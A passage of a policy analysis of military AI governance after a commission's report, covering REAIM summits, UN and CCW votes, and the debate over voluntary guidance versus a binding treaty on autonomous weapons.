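The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine that voted against. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to RSIS, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

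The vote suggests that the legally binding commitment the Commission preferred has little chance for now. It does not show that the governments opposing the resolution want a machine to decide on a launch, since three of them promised in 2022 not to allow this. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope or to its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Nothing on the public record connects the resolution to the report.

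The same is true of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). The agreement Bessent described covers more than nuclear decisions, and because it is unwritten, it is much easier to disown. If there is a precedent, it is the Biden-Xi understanding of 2024, which the Commission cited, so on this point the Commission was following earlier diplomacy.

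### National policies and armed forces

No government seems to have published a strategy, military doctrine or procurement rule that cites the report. The Dutch letter to parliament comes closest, as it mentions work under way at the defence ministry.

In the consultations before the A Coruña summit, states reported progress of their own, describing new AI strategies, frameworks for their defence ministries, and good practice in procurement and legal review. Afina credits the "catalytic effect" of the regional dialogue that the REAIM governments had organised. UNIDIR ran the consultations, and South Korea and Spain funded her study, so she was not a disinterested judge. The report can have had very little to do with this progress, because four of the five meetings took place between May and August 2025, before the report came out, and the fifth followed in December.

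The United Kingdom, which helped pay for the Commission's work and endorsed Pathways to Action, is a useful test of the report's influence on policy. Since the summit, a new British government has signed military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States. The Ukrainian deal lets British developers train their systems on battlefield data. The government also plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. They want the government to invest in guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency about how it introduces the technology.

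A year after the Commission recommended rigorous tests, two specialists were calling for mandatory testing in Britain, so the report had not settled the question even in a country that had backed the Commission. British forces may well test their systems carefully without a rule requiring it.

The report may have influenced policy without being cited. At the A Coruña summit, the Commission held a closed meeting on cooperation between armed forces and research centres, with participants from Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Kingdom. The day before the summit, HCSS and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran a workshop on the RACI matrix. This management tool is a grid that shows, for each task, who does the work, who answers for the result, who must be consulted and who must be told.

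An army could use the method to decide who signs off when a contractor retrains its targeting software. It is dull, but probably more useful to a procurement officer than another declaration. HCSS says the session yielded insights for future standards, but it has not named an armed force that adopted the method.

### The next summit

After the A Coruña meeting, it was unclear whether REAIM would continue. RSIS noted that the meeting had ended without any indication of a summit in 2027. At the Geneva talks in June, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security.

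Kenya commented on the report's drafts, so it knows the report better than most potential hosts would. It could also help REAIM widen its support, which is mostly European. Just Security suggests that the organisers start by giving countries of the global south better access to the people who develop the technology. It also notes that the United States, though hostile to governance through the UN, has not rejected REAIM in the same way.

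Many governments told Afina that they would rather negotiate with one another at the UN, and she reports that REAIM's future depends on supporting that work without competing with it. RSIS wants the next summit to move away from outcome documents and look for concrete ways to implement guardrails. This would suit the report, which is mostly about implementation, but it would also remove the only kind of text in which governments have so far agreed to mention the report.

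## Is voluntary guidance enough without a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons went to the A Coruña summit to argue that governments were drafting the wrong kind of text. In a press release, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, dismissed the summit's expected outcome as "unenforceable guidelines". The campaign was criticising REAIM and did not mention the Commission's report, although most of the argument would apply to the report too.

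### The case for binding law

Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's head of policy, cited the use of unregulated military AI in Gaza and Ukraine and warned that battlefield technology often ends up with police and border forces. She wanted laws to cover the military AI on the summit's agenda as well as autonomous weapons.

In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which predates the report, Stop Killer Robots thinks that a treaty on autonomous weapons alone "may not be enough" and wants states to consider other legal instruments. It cites press accounts that people in the Israeli army approved huge numbers of software-generated human targets at high speed and with minimal scrutiny. The campaign argues that a strike approved this way is not far from one by an autonomous weapon, because the human approval is only nominal. It would also take little technical change for an army to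 connect the software's target list to an armed drone and leave out the officer. The campaign found the principles that states had adopted by then "too weak and vague" to prevent harm to civilians.

Yanitra Kumaraguru repeated Stop Killer Robots' case on 17 October 2025, the day after the report's launch event at the UN, but did not mention the report. In her statement, *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025), she named Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen as conflicts in which armed forces use decision support systems, and asked for rules for developers as well as armies.

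A treaty could add legal force that the Commission's advice lacks. An army that follows the report might restrict its targeting software to armoured vehicles in open country, but it could drop that limit during a war, and no other state could object in law as long as the strikes complied with existing rules. A state that had accepted the limit in a treaty would have to breach the treaty or withdraw from it. Weapons treaties also tend to lead their members to pass national laws, which give courts and procurement officials definite rules to apply.

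The wars in Gaza and Ukraine are somewhat weaker evidence for a treaty than the campaign suggests. International humanitarian law already binds the armies in both wars, so some of the harm may come from breaches of existing law, which a new treaty would not necessarily stop. The campaign replies that armies are using these tools without specific agreed rules. This argument is more convincing for autonomous weapons than for targeting software. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that people who use an autonomous weapon probably won't know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify how much of this uncertainty is acceptable, so each army now decides for itself. A protocol could limit where and for how long these weapons operate, and what types of target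 they attack.

### What guidance covers that a treaty might miss

Guidance can cover software that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not. In September 2026 the expert group that meets under the CCW agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on the conference documents, the description covers systems that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing. An officer who approves each name on a computer's list has arguably decided both, even if he spent only a few seconds on each name.

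A treaty with that definition would probably not cover Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, but the Commission's report does deal with software of this kind. For now, then, the only text written specifically for the tools that Stop Killer Robots found most alarming in Gaza is guidance that an army can ignore.

Guidance can also address companies directly. The Dutch ministers described the report as advice for states, armed forces and the AI industry, whereas a treaty binds states, which must then pass laws to bind companies. Companies have more reason to obey a law with penalties than to follow advice, but such a law might take a decade, and guidance can reach the engineers who are designing these systems now.

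The United States has made the fullest case that voluntary guidance can move faster than a treaty, though it was writing about autonomous weapons, not the Commission's report. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, it argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. The record supports this. REAIM produced three documents in three years, while the CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But easy revision also makes a text easier to weaken. The next REAIM document after the Seoul summit, 17 months later, omitted the summit's wording on human control of nuclear weapons.

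Another argument is that voluntary rules can prepare the ground for a convention, an option the Commission left open. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, and states agreed a treaty on the subject within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Early drafting helps once governments are willing to bind themselves, but in that case they became willing only after the disaster. The record on autonomous weapons is less encouraging, because the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019 but still had not agreed to negotiate a protocol seven years later.

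The Dutch government holds that states can pursue both voluntary guidance and a treaty. In their letter to parliament of December 2025, filed under *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), the defence and foreign ministers called the discussions on military AI and on autonomous weapons "separate and complementary". The Netherlands worked on both, chairing the CCW's expert group from 2024 to 2026 while sponsoring the Commission. The ministers hoped that the expert group would agree on elements of a possible instrument, including prohibitions, and thought it important that states which develop or use autonomous weapons take part.

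This division of labour probably helps explain why the report contains so little about autonomous weapons, and it suggests how commissioners who want a ban could endorse the report. Stuart Russell argued for a ban in 2023, and Toby Walsh helped organise an open letter from AI researchers calling for one in 2015. Neither had to give up that position, because the report encourages the treaty talks to continue and does not oppose a ban. But a minister who read only the recommendations would not learn that two of the Commission's best-known scientists had wanted one.

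### The major powers resisted both routes

Supporters of voluntary texts expect the major powers to accept them more readily than a treaty. The outcome at A Coruña did little to support that expectation, since neither the United States nor China endorsed Pathways to Action.

The CCW had more, though still limited, success with soft language. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair announced that the expert group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither Russia nor the United States had blocked it. The text lists measures that states should take to comply with humanitarian law. They should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of use, be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias.

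Much of this resembles responsibility by design, but the group had been developing its text since 2024, so the resemblance is not evidence that the Commission influenced it. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had only restated general principles because they could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict. The text lacked two bans that the ICRC wanted, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. In its August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots had expressed a related fear that the draft's focus on complying with existing law would push the broader idea of meaningful human control into the background.

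The next decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) reported in October that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report carried by ABC News names the same seven states. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested allowing two years. The United States wanted a five-year mandate for a voluntary document.

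| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Two sources put support for a binding treaty at about 100 states. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* dates from the middle of the conference week. The campaign has an interest in a high figure, but The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, also put support at some 100 states. Before the conference, on 29 October, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution urging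 the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. The vote overstates support for a treaty because an instrument need not be binding.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

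Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Friday afternoon's draft used the term "framework protocol". Nobody in the room seems to have been able to explain it, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. Under the two o'clock version, states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and states were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

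Løvold is a partisan observer of closed meetings, but the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed part of the account. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports him saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

Observers disagree about whether Russia and the United States share the blame. Activists accused both of blocking stronger language. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says diplomats saw Russia as filibustering and the Americans as seeking a text acceptable to everyone. Both governments got an outcome they could accept, since the experts must work by consensus and either government can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

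Stop Killer Robots called the result of the Geneva talks "a watered-down mandate that fails to chart a clear path" to a binding instrument. In October it had urged states to reject any mandate for less than a protocol, calling it a waste of resources. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose diplomat had chaired the conference, saw a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief who had praised the Commission's report, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was half full or half empty.

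The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which called only for elements of an instrument. The experts must now write the instrument itself and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Their first session begins on 1 March 2027. They may well end up with a voluntary text, in which case the supposed treaty route will have produced more soft law, though on autonomous weapons, the subject on which the Commission recommended least.

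### Which states support both?

If voluntary guidance were weakening support for a treaty, states that backed one should be less willing to back the other. In the small sample of seven states that proposed the one-year negotiation, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama also endorsed Pathways to Action. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on the Spanish foreign ministry's list of endorsing states.

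Four governments endorsed the summit text and still pushed for binding law nine months later, which fits the Dutch view that the two tracks are complementary. It is unclear why the other three did not endorse it. They may have thought the text too weak, or had reasons unrelated to its content. Seven states are also a very small sample, and the strongest supporters of a treaty are the least likely to let a voluntary text distract them.

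Most of the governments closest to the Commission did not join a November 2025 UN working paper on negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it for a group of more than 40 states, including all seven that later made the proposal. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. Of the six countries whose ministries had commented on the Commission's drafts, only Spain was in the group. The Netherlands was chairing the talks and had good reason to stay neutral. Britain, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea were also absent.

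The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reports that Britain and South Korea prefer a non-binding agreement at the Review Conference. If so, two of the governments that did most for the Commission or for REAIM want voluntary rules for autonomous weapons as well as for other military AI. That would worry anyone who counts on guidance leading to a treaty. However, the account should be treated with caution, because it says the same of France and Germany, although both joined the 2025 working paper, and elsewhere describes European states as open to a protocol. Some of these states may have been willing to negotiate without yet wanting to be bound.

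### A treaty without the objectors

Campaigners now want to get round the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a state can propose a new protocol in writing and the UN convenes a conference if a majority of members agree. That takes 65 members, and by August, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, but some of them had in mind negotiations by consensus. Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so objectors could try to restore the veto.

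The alternative is a treaty outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a text within 15 months. A majority could do that without Russia or the United States. 日本時事新聞 argues against this from Japan's position, saying that a protocol that China, North Korea, Russia and the United States did not join would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons untouched. In 2024 the Japanese government said it preferred effective rules, with the states that have the technology taking part, to legally binding ones.

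Past weapons treaties give some support to each side. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before any army had used it, and China, Russia and the United States all joined. But armies had little use for blinding lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine both want autonomous drones. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions went ahead without those three countries. Its members destroyed the stockpiles they had declared, but Russia and Ukraine never joined, and both have fired cluster munitions in their current war. Lithuania left the convention in 2025 to have the option of using cluster munitions against a Russian attack.
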